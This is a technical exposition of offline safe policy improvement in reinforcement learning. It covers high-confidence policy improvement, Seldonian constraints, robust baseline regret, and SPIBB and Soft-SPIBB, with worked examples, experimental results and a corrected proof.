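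$$\mu(a|s)=\alpha\,\pi(a|s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a|s),$$

and choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the search data. With $\alpha=0.5$, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70%. This is a form of behavior regularization, and it also keeps the weights small. Mixing 10% of "always B" into the worked log's old policy lowers the largest weight from 12.5 to 2.15 and raises the Hoeffding bound from −0.93 to 0.26.

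Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm with $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho_-$ set to the initial policy's estimated return. On mountain car, the version with the capped bound never changed the policy with only 50 trajectories. It found safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

They also ran an incremental version, Daedalus, which is not purely offline because it collects new trajectories with the best policy accepted so far. The tasks were mountain car, a 4 × 4 gridworld, and choosing online advertisements using data from a Fortune 20 company. The bootstrap bound could certify improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. No run in the gridworld or advertising task accepted a bad policy, and the error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

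These results are weaker evidence about repeated use than about a single test. The paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this bound to $k\delta$, so with $\delta = 5\%$, the chance over ten rounds is only guaranteed to be at most 50%. The version in the experiments also reused old test data, which can influence later candidates, so even the guarantee for each round is only approximate after the first policy change. All the guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same, which is doubtful for web users.

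### Constraints other than reward

A policy can earn more reward and still cause a harm that the reward does not fully capture. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalized the method to let users define what the algorithm must avoid. The user supplies a measure $g$ that is positive when behavior is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

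$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned solution})\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The researchers call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The procedure again splits the data, selects a candidate and tests it. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case where the only unacceptable outcome is a fall in reward.

In one experiment, a policy set insulin doses before meals in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The constraint prohibited new policies from increasing low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and test to language models. *Conformal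 Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

### The horizon problem

A trajectory's importance weight is the product of its per-step probability ratios. Suppose a task lasts 50 steps, and at each one the old policy has an 80% chance of taking the action that the new policy always takes. Each matching step has a ratio of 1.25, so a trajectory that matches the new policy throughout has a weight of $1.25^{50}$, or about 70,000. Only about one logged trajectory in 70,000 does so, and all the others have a weight of 0. A log of 10,000 trajectories has an 87% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is 0 no matter how good the new policy is.

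Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state the general result. If no action's probability ratio exceeds $C$, the task lasts $H$ steps and the log has $n$ trajectories, the error is at most on the order of

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}\log\frac1\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon. It stays manageable if the new policy is very close to the old one. For example, with a ratio of at most 1.02 per step, no weight exceeds 2.7 after 50 steps.

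Their example of needless difficulty has one state and two actions, which the old policy picks at random. A moderately large log is enough to estimate accurately what each action does, so evaluating "always take action 1" should be easy. But over 50 steps, importance sampling needs whole trajectories that contain only action 1, which occur about once in $10^{15}$ trajectories. The method does not use the fact that every trajectory passes through the same state. This helps when the recorded state omits something important, because importance sampling does not rely on the Markov assumption.

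Doubly robust estimators add a model to reduce the variance. They start from the model's prediction $\hat q$ and use importance weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision,

$$\hat V=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat q(a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\beta(a_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(a_i)\big).$$

If the weights are right and the model was fitted on other data, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor. Suppose a model predicts 0.55 for B in the worked log, where all eight B rewards are 0.60. The estimate is still 0.60, but the sample variance falls from about 4.2 to 0.03. The variance falls less when rewards are noisier, and Hoeffding's bound doesn't improve because a prediction error can still have a weight of 12.5.

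Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights to reduce variance, but over long horizons neither it nor doubly robust estimation removes the exponential growth in general. Jiang and Xie find that the two have similar data requirements. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) makes the same point about exponential growth for doubly robust methods when the data do not contain the full Markov state. When the data do contain it, more efficient methods can use it, though in large problems they need further assumptions about the functions that represent values. In a small gridworld, Laroche and colleagues found that high-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but well short of optimal.

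Researchers are still working on reliable confidence intervals. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped" and proposes generating new trajectories from a fitted model to estimate uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs intervals for individual returns using weights over short segments of a trajectory, since weights over long ones are hard to estimate. For cases where one can still choose the data-collecting policy, *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) designs it to reduce variance. Other recent work avoids large weights by evaluating only small changes to current practice, and *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* extends that work.

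### Maximizing the worst-case improvement

A test of the whole policy accepts or rejects all its changes together, so it can also discard a clear improvement in one state because of a doubtful change in another. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use a model to decide state by state which changes to accept.

They assume that the rewards are known and estimate the transition probabilities from the log. For each state-action pair, an error bound $e(s,a)$ limits how far the true probabilities can be from the estimates. Together these limits define a set $\Xi$ of plausible environments. With $N$ records of a pair, one valid choice is

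$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}},$$

which measures the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That sum can never exceed 2. In a problem with 36 states and 4 actions, the size of their test grid, the bound at 95% confidence rules nothing out until a pair has 17 records.

A common approach accepts a new policy only if its worst return over $\Xi$ is at least the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues show how wasteful this can be. In their example, both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either −10 or +10, and the new policy earns 1 more in a state that the model describes accurately. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the standard test rejects it. But it is better by 1 in both environments. The researchers therefore compare the two policies within the same environment:

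$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big),$$

where $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of $\pi$ in environment $\xi$ and $\pi_B$ is the baseline. Keeping the baseline always scores 0, so the solution's worst-case improvement is never negative. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, the solution is at least as good as the baseline.

The best solution may have to randomize. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two plausible environments and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

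Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, meaning a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of difficult problems. The hard part is finding the worst environment. For a single policy, an imaginary adversary can choose the most harmful transitions one state at a time, much as in ordinary planning. Here the adversary must choose one set of transitions that makes the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. In a state that both policies visit, transitions that hurt the new policy may also hurt the baseline, so the adversary cannot choose them for each state separately.

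Petrik and colleagues prove the hardness by encoding Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The adversary's choices of transitions represent the variables' values. They set the rewards so that the new policy can return −1 while the baseline returns +1 only when those values satisfy the formula. Finding out whether the worst difference between the two returns is −2 therefore settles whether the formula can be satisfied.

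The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then a constant, so only the new policy's worst-case return has to be optimized, which takes polynomial time. The practical algorithm sets $e(s,a)=0$ for the baseline's actions, as if their transitions were known exactly, because a log collected by the baseline contains many examples of them. In a simulated customer-service grid, averaged over 40 runs, this approximation reliably improved on the baseline and did much better than the other methods when data were scarce. Optimizing a policy directly on the estimated model could give much worse results than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most cases on a battery-trading problem, though those averages cover only five runs.

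Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no formal safety proof and that its central assumption is very restrictive. Petrik and colleagues consider a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state. If the baseline instead gives every action some probability, the assumption sets every error to zero, and the algorithm treats the estimated model as exact. Because the baseline in the worked log takes C 2% of the time, the algorithm, if extended to uncertain rewards, would treat C's two lucky results as exact and choose C.

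## Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB)

Unlike the approximation by Petrik and colleagues, SPIBB counts the records of every action, including those that the baseline takes. If the log contains an action often enough in a given state, the new policy may change that action's probability there. Otherwise, it copies the baseline's probability, a step that Laroche and colleagues call "bootstrapping".

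Unlike high-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB does not accept or reject a policy as a whole, and it needs no held-out test data. But it needs the baseline's action probabilities, and its theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. Simão and colleagues later proved guarantees for a baseline estimated from the data.

### From the percentile criterion to a count threshold

Many different environments could have produced the same log. An older objective, the percentile criterion, weights each environment $M$ by its probability given the log $\mathcal{D}$:

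$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{M|\mathcal{D}}\big[\rho(\pi,M)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{M|\mathcal{D}}\big(\rho(\pi,M)\ge\rho(\pi_B,M)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

As before, $\rho(\pi,M)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $\pi_B$ is the baseline. The user tolerates a loss of up to $\zeta$ relative to the baseline, and accepts a probability of at most $\delta$ of losing more. The policy must have the highest average return among those that meet this condition.

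Both the average and the constraint involve infinitely many environments, so the problem is intractable. Laroche and colleagues replace the average with the return in a single estimated environment, $\hat M$, which uses the transition frequencies and average rewards in the log. For the constraint, they use a set $\Xi$ of plausible environments, as Petrik and colleagues do, but allow for errors in the rewards as well as the transitions:

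$$\max_\pi\ \rho(\pi,\hat M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi,M)\ge\rho(\pi_B,M)-\zeta\ \text{ for every } M\in\Xi.$$

If the log contains every state-action pair often enough, an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues shows that the best policy in $\hat M$ is safe. The required number of records for each pair is

$$\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta},$$

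where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return. Real logs rarely come close, because a sensible baseline avoids some actions. One neglected pair is enough to make the bound useless, and this happened in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

SPIBB therefore lets some pairs fall short. The user chooses a threshold $N$, and the algorithm collects the under-observed pairs in a set

$$\mathcal{U}=\{(s,a): n(s,a)<N\},$$

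where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. The new policy must satisfy $\pi(a|s)=\pi_B(a|s)$ for every pair in $\mathcal{U}$. Among the policies that do, SPIBB looks for the one with the highest return in $\hat M$. The baseline itself always qualifies, so there is always a solution.

This restriction can exclude policies that meet the original constraint, so SPIBB may miss the best safe policy. But SPIBB takes about as long as ordinary planning, while the exact method of Petrik and colleagues is NP-hard.

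### The greedy projection

SPIBB uses policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. It computes the Q-function of the current policy in $\hat M$, then uses that Q-function to improve the policy. SPIBB replaces the usual greedy improvement step with a "greedy projection":

1. Set the probability of every action to zero.
2. Give each under-observed action the baseline's probability for it.
3. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions.
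4. Give that whole sum to whichever of those other actions has the highest estimated value.

The algorithm starts from the baseline and repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the best permitted policy in $\hat M$.

In the worked log, a threshold of $N=5$ makes C and D under-observed, with two records and none. SPIBB copies their baseline probabilities, 0.02 and 0. The baseline gives A and B a total of 0.98, and B has the higher estimate, so B receives all of it. The new policy's true value is

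$$0.98\times0.60+0.02\times0.10=0.590,$$

compared with 0.500 for the baseline. Other thresholds give different results:

| Threshold $N$ | Under-observed actions | New policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | D | always C | 0.100 |
| 3 to 8 | C, D | B 98%, C 2% | 0.590 |
| 9 or more | at least B, C, D | same as the baseline | 0.500 |

With $N=10$, for example, only A has enough records. It gets back its own 0.90, so nothing changes.

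At $N=5$, the values estimated from the log are 0.607 for the new policy and 0.517 for the baseline. Both are 0.017 too high because of C's two lucky rewards. Since the two policies take C equally often, the errors cancel in the difference, and the estimated improvement of 0.090 equals the true improvement.

In a log of 1,000 decisions with the same proportions, C would have 20 records, so with a threshold of 10, SPIBB would no longer have to keep the baseline's probability for C. C's average reward would almost certainly be well below B's, so SPIBB would choose B every time.

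SPIBB can also work without an explicit model of the environment. The model-free version trains a Q-function on the target

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in\,\mathcal{U}(s')}\pi_B(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')+\Big(\sum_{a'\notin\,\mathcal{U}(s')}\pi_B(a'|s')\Big)\max_{a'\notin\,\mathcal{U}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s')$ contains the under-observed actions in the next state. The first sum averages over those actions using the baseline's probabilities. The second part gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. In problems with finitely many states and actions, this target has a single solution, which is the Q-function of the policy that the model-based version finds.

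Suppose a logged action gives no immediate reward and leads to the state in the worked log, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $N=5$. The bracket is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0 × 1.2 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.607, so the target is 0.546. Ordinary Q-learning would use D's estimate of 1.2 and get 1.08. Batch-constrained Q-learning would use C's 0.95 and get 0.855. If the baseline took D one time in 200, the network's poor estimate for D would add only 0.006 to the bracket. The target therefore multiplies the error in a rarely chosen action's estimate by a small probability.

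### The safety theorem

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that SPIBB finds and $M^*$ the true environment. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\rho(\hat\pi,M^*)\ge\rho(\pi_B,M^*)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\Big[\rho(\hat\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_B,\hat M)\Big].$$

The square root, written $\varepsilon$, bounds how far the estimated transitions and rewards can be from the true ones after $N$ records. It includes $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ because the proof covers every possible set of next states. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a planning horizon, which is 20 steps when $\gamma=0.95$. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, which can't be negative because SPIBB could have chosen the baseline.

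The user chooses the threshold $N$, and a large enough value makes the error term as small as desired for any log. However, SPIBB may then copy the baseline everywhere, which is safe but yields no improvement.

The first step of the proof covers pairs with at least $N$ records. A concentration inequality, which limits how much averages are likely to differ from their expected values, implies that the estimates for all of these pairs are probably within $\varepsilon$ of their true values.

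The under-observed pairs need a different argument, because their estimates can be arbitrarily bad. Laroche and colleagues combine several steps into one extended action, which begins with a well-observed action, includes any under-observed actions that the baseline takes next, and ends when the baseline would choose a well-observed action again. All permitted policies take under-observed actions with the same probabilities as the baseline, so they differ only in which extended actions they start.

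The baseline also collected the log, so the log records what happens during these extended actions. The first action in each has at least $N$ records, even if some later steps are rare. The proof can therefore use an estimate of the whole extended action's result without a good estimate for every step.

An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each extended action changes the value of a policy by at most $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the model's value estimate is too high by this amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline. The true improvement is therefore at least the predicted improvement minus $4\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which proves the theorem. Conservative Q-learning has a safety theorem of a similar form.

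For a fixed $V_{\max}$, the error term grows in proportion to the horizon, so the number of records needed grows with the square of the horizon. This is much slower than the exponential growth that can occur with importance sampling.

### What the theorem requires in a small gridworld

Laroche and colleagues' main test environment has 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm in the theorem is 25.6 and the error term is $80\varepsilon$.

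| Threshold $N$ | $\varepsilon$ | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.20 | 256 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.57 |
| 33,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The baseline's return in this gridworld is 0.4 and the lowest possible return is 0, so no policy can lose more than 0.4, and a bound of 128 is vacuous. At $N=5$, even the first step of the proof is vacuous, because $\varepsilon$ is 3.20 and the largest possible difference in probabilities is 2.

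Reducing the error term to 0.1 takes about 33 million records for each state-action pair whose probability SPIBB can change. The largest datasets in the experiments had 10,000 trajectories, which is only around 200,000 decisions in total, since a return of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in roughly 18 steps.

Most of the 33 million comes from how the proof accumulates errors. The figure is the product of $(80/0.1)^2=640{,}000$ and $2\times25.6=51.2$. The first factor comes from the desired precision and the assumption that errors push in the most harmful direction throughout the horizon, while the second comes from the concentration inequality. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives tighter bounds, but these still require more than 10 million records per pair in a problem with 100 states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025)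 also aims to reduce the data requirement.

The theorem requires a lot of data even without a long horizon. For the single decision in the worked log, with a discount factor of 0, the error term at $N=5$ is 6.1. With a predicted improvement of 0.090, certifying that the new policy is no worse than the baseline would require about 22,800 records of B. Since the baseline takes B 8% of the time, the log would need about 285,000 decisions. The Hoeffding test in the previous section needed only about 23,400 to accept "always B". SPIBB's theorem has an advantage over importance sampling only when decisions follow one another over many steps.

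### A variant that may take rare actions less often

SPIBB also copies the baseline's mistakes. If the baseline occasionally takes a bad action, SPIBB keeps taking it at the same rate until the log has enough records of that action. Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser rule, $\pi(a|s)\le\pi_B(a|s)$ for under-observed pairs, which lets the policy take these actions less often than the baseline, or never, but not more often.

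The projection for this variant goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An under-observed action receives its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is smaller. The first well-observed action receives everything that remains. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
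|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The estimated values of the three policies are 2.6, 3.0 and 3.2. Neither version increases the probability of action 4, even though that action has a high estimated value. The looser version drops action 1, even though the low estimate for that action is based on few records.

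On the worked log with $N=5$, both versions give the same policy because C's estimate is high. If both tries of C had earned 0, the looser version would have always chosen B, for a value of 0.600 instead of 0.590.

The variant loses the safety guarantee because the new policy may not take under-observed actions as often as the baseline does. An excellent action could look bad after two unlucky tries, and the variant would then remove it. But in any one state, the variant can lower an action's probability by no more than the probability the baseline gave it. If the baseline is sensible, the actions it seldom takes are also more likely to be bad than good. In most of Laroche and colleagues' tests, the variant was safer and performed better than the version with the guarantee.

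Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. Across two benchmarks, the best method in the SPIBB family was one of their own, which has no guarantee and likewise does not penalize making uncertain actions less likely.

### Results over 100,000 logs

The gridworld is a 5 × 5 grid with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The baseline is a fixed random policy with a return of 0.4, and the optimal policy's return is 0.6.

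Laroche and colleagues generated a log, trained a policy on it with each algorithm, and computed each policy's true return. They repeated this 100,000 times, with logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They reported the mean return and the average over the worst 1% of runs, which shows how badly an algorithm does when the log happens to be unfavorable.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" compares SPIBB with four other methods. "Basic RL" chooses the best policy in the estimated model without restriction. Robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of plausible environments. Reward-adjusted planning subtracts a penalty $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ from the estimated reward of each state-action pair. The fourth method is high-confidence policy improvement.

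The researchers tuned the competing algorithms, and the best settings were often far from those the theory supports. High-confidence policy improvement performed best with a permitted error rate of 90%. For reward-adjusted planning, the theory calls for a reward penalty of about $100/\sqrt{n}$, but the best penalty was $0.003/\sqrt{n}$. Robust and reward-adjusted planning also include a safety test, which failed every time, so the researchers reported both methods' results without it.

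With $N=5$, the looser SPIBB variant and reward-adjusted planning had the highest mean returns, and the SPIBB variant with the guarantee had a slightly lower mean return. Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but its return did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well below optimal.

The algorithms differed more clearly in their worst 1% of runs. The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline. The version with the guarantee did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline for low values of $N$ on logs of 10 trajectories. Reward-adjusted planning had a good mean but some disastrous runs on small logs.

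Basic RL sometimes produced very bad policies even from large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log might contain them only once or twice. If such an action happened to turn out well, basic RL could build its policy around it, as with action C in the worked log. Wienhöft and colleagues later ran the gridworld and two other environments 1,000 times for each log size. In all three, the worst runs of basic RL performed much worse than the baseline at several log sizes.

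Robust planning was too cautious. Its policies stayed near the center of the grid, where data was plentiful, instead of going to the goal. The transitions near the goal were less certain, so the worst-case estimate made them look dangerous. Reward-adjusted planning also avoided the goal when $\kappa$ was 0.004 or more, and behaved like basic RL when $\kappa$ was 0.002 or less. SPIBB was easier to tune. Raising $N$ to 20 made it more cautious, but it remained safe and came close to optimal on large logs.

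### Weak baselines, strong baselines and other people's data

To find out when SPIBB helps, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with four actions per state, each leading to one of four possible next states. The environments had 50 states according to the main text, but 25 according to the appendix. The team built baselines at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0 is uniformly random behavior and 1 is optimal.

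With a baseline at 0.1, almost any change is an improvement. Basic RL and reward-adjusted planning did best, both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small logs but matched them on larger ones.

When the baseline is at 0.9, a new policy can improve on it only slightly but can do much worse. The looser SPIBB variant had the highest mean return, with reward-adjusted planning, the stricter SPIBB variant and basic RL close behind. In the worst 1% of runs, however, only the two SPIBB algorithms counted as safe.

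"Safe" here allows some loss relative to the baseline. The researchers still consider a result good if the loss is half the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy. For example, if the baseline scores 0.9 and the optimal policy scores 1, a policy that scores 0.85 is still good. They say the theorem predicts this loss, but with 50 states and the $N=10$ they used, its error term is about 236, which is compatible with any loss.

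The looser variant with $N=10$ was safe at all nine levels and for every log size, while reward-adjusted planning was unsafe in many settings with a strong baseline and a small log.

In another gridworld experiment, a uniformly random policy collected the data, violating the assumption that the baseline did so. SPIBB still used the original baseline as its fallback. Because the random policy tried every action often, basic RL became safe with 100 trajectories. SPIBB with $N=20$ still clearly outperformed the competing algorithms. Neither version of SPIBB was completely safe when $N$ was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

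The stricter variant was now slightly better than the looser one. When the baseline collects the log, an action with few records in a frequently visited state is one the baseline seldom takes, so it is probably a poor action. In a random log, the number of records doesn't reflect how often the baseline takes an action. An action it takes 90% of the time may have only two records, and the looser variant can drop that action entirely if both had poor outcomes.

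### The helicopter task

Laroche and colleagues also combined the model-free target with DQN to create SPIBB-DQN. They tested it on a simulated helicopter that starts in one corner of a square area and should leave it as close as possible to the opposite corner. The state is the helicopter's position and velocity in two dimensions, both affected by random noise. Nine actions set the thrust along each dimension to backward, zero or forward. The final reward ranges from −1 to 10, and flying too fast ends the attempt with a reward of −1. The baseline is a partly trained DQN agent with some randomness added to its choices.

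Exact counts are useless here because the helicopter almost never visits the same state twice. SPIBB-DQN therefore uses a "pseudo-count", to which each record of the same action adds $\max(0,1-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the logged state and the current one. Records at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 would give a pseudo-count of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. This rule suits the task because nearby positions and velocities have similar consequences. It would make less sense for images, where a small difference in pixels can matter a lot.

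The researchers generated 20 logs of each size and trained 15 times on each log, giving 300 runs per size. Ordinary DQN, equivalent to $N=0$, did much worse than the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, its mean score was about −0.5, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. In later results on Laroche and colleagues' conference slides, its mean was 0.22, but the worst 10% still averaged −1.

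SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean score with thresholds of 1 or more, and beat the baseline's average over the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. In a preliminary test with one log, ordinary DQN learned very different policies depending on the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Part of DQN's unreliability therefore came from training rather than from unlucky logs. In the same test, SPIBB-DQN's results were stable with thresholds of 4 or more.

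SPIBB-DQN's improvement over the baseline also depended on the amount of noise in the helicopter's movement. With less noise, the baseline performed better and was harder to improve on. With a lot of noise, no policy could aim well, but SPIBB-DQN still beat the baseline.

The safety theorem assumes a finite number of states and exact counts, so it does not cover SPIBB-DQN. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that standard safe policy improvement methods, including SPIBB, do not consider how the state representation is learned. The helicopter results are therefore evidence that the copying rule is useful with neural networks on a task with only four state variables and a suitable measure of distance.

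### How far the guarantee explains the results

The thresholds that worked were between about 5 and 20, far below the millions that the theorem requires. The gap persists in later work. Scholl and colleagues searched for the best-performing settings and chose thresholds of 10 and 7 for their two benchmarks. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 3 on three benchmarks and 7 on a fourth, and described the counts needed for a tight guarantee as "prohibitively large".

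In these environments, 10 records are often enough because an average over 10 outcomes is usually accurate enough to rank actions, and the errors at different steps are not all in the worst direction. The theorem cannot explain this because its bound must also hold in environments where they are.

The proof is more useful for explaining why the copying rule helps. For any $N$, the new policy gives under-observed actions the same probabilities as the baseline does, so SPIBB cannot raise its estimated value by taking a rare, overrated action more often. The remaining errors involve actions with at least $N$ records and shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The comparison with basic RL supports this explanation. Both algorithms plan in the same estimated model and differ mainly in the copying rule, yet only basic RL produced disastrous policies from large logs.

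The proof also helps to explain why SPIBB is robust to a badly chosen setting. If $N$ is too high, the new policy just stays closer to the baseline, whereas too large a reward penalty can produce a policy far worse than the baseline, like the ones that avoided the goal. This matters for a hospital, which would have to choose $N$ without trying out the resulting policies. If its current practice is acceptable, choosing a high value gives up some improvement but carries little risk.

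That last condition is essential because the guarantee is only relative to the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB on Frozen Lake, a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes, using a baseline that was half random. On small logs, SPIBB produced policies that failed to reach the goal and still took unsafe actions. They then added a "shield", which uses the log and a list of unsafe states to block actions whose worst-case risk is too high. They applied it to both the baseline and the new policy, because an unshielded baseline would reintroduce dangerous actions wherever the log had too few records.

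## Corrections and extensions to SPIBB

SPIBB's count threshold creates an abrupt cutoff. With a threshold of 10, B's eight records in the worked log have no effect, but two more would let the algorithm move nearly all of the probability to B.

### A budget instead of a threshold

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace the switch with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, lets the new policy change any action's probability, but changes to poorly recorded actions cost more. In every state, the policy must satisfy

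$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Moving probability $m$ from one action to another therefore costs $m$ times the sum of their two errors. SPIBB is the special case in which every under-observed action has an infinite error and every other action has an error of $\epsilon/2$.

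For the worked log, take $e=1/\sqrt{n}$ and a budget of 0.1. The errors are 0.105 for A, 0.354 for B, 0.707 for C and infinite for D. The two tries of C averaged 0.95, although its true reward is 0.10. Despite C's large error, this average gives it the largest estimated gain per unit of budget, so Soft-SPIBB moves 0.123 of probability from A to C, and the true value falls from 0.500 to 0.451. If the two tries had averaged 0.10, Soft-SPIBB would have moved all of C's probability to B, along with 0.172 from A, raising the true value to 0.527. The budget limits the loss from C's lucky record but doesn't prevent it, whereas SPIBB with a threshold between 3 and 8 would never have raised C's probability.

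The exact version of Soft-SPIBB solves a small linear program in each state. A faster approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until the error budget runs out.

Nadjahi and colleagues tested both versions of Soft-SPIBB on random environments with 50 states and a strong baseline, whose performance was 0.9 on the scale from random to optimal. The approximate version beat both SPIBB variants, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Basic RL and reward-adjusted planning had higher averages but were unsafe. In a harsher test on the worst 0.1% of runs, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was at level 0.9 and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories.

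### The flaw in the proof

The original safety theorem for Soft-SPIBB assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. For some constant $\kappa<1/\gamma$, every state-action pair must satisfy

$$\sum_{s',a'}P(s'|s,a)\,\pi_B(a'|s')\,e(s',a')\;\le\;\kappa\,e(s,a).$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected error at the next step can be only about 5% larger than the present one.

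Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment that breaks this condition. One state has a single action, which leads to each of $n$ end states with equal probability. If there are two end states and the log contains 100 records of the action, an even split gives each end state 50 records, so its error is $\sqrt2$ times that of the first state. An uneven split makes the average error larger. Two end states break the condition for any discount factor above 0.707, and more end states break it for lower discount factors.

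This environment is ordinary, since any treatment with several possible outcomes divides the patients in the same way. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log that met the condition at every state-action pair. The good test results remain valid, but the theorem does not explain them.

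The repair starts from another theorem in the original paper, which covers policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state. The full Soft-SPIBB algorithm does not enforce this property, so Scholl and colleagues add it as a second constraint:

$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\;\ge\;\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi_B(a|s).$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average of the returns that followed action $a$ in state $s$ in the log. The original theorem used values from the estimated model, but its proof relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent outcomes. With the new estimate, the policy loses at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the baseline, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return.

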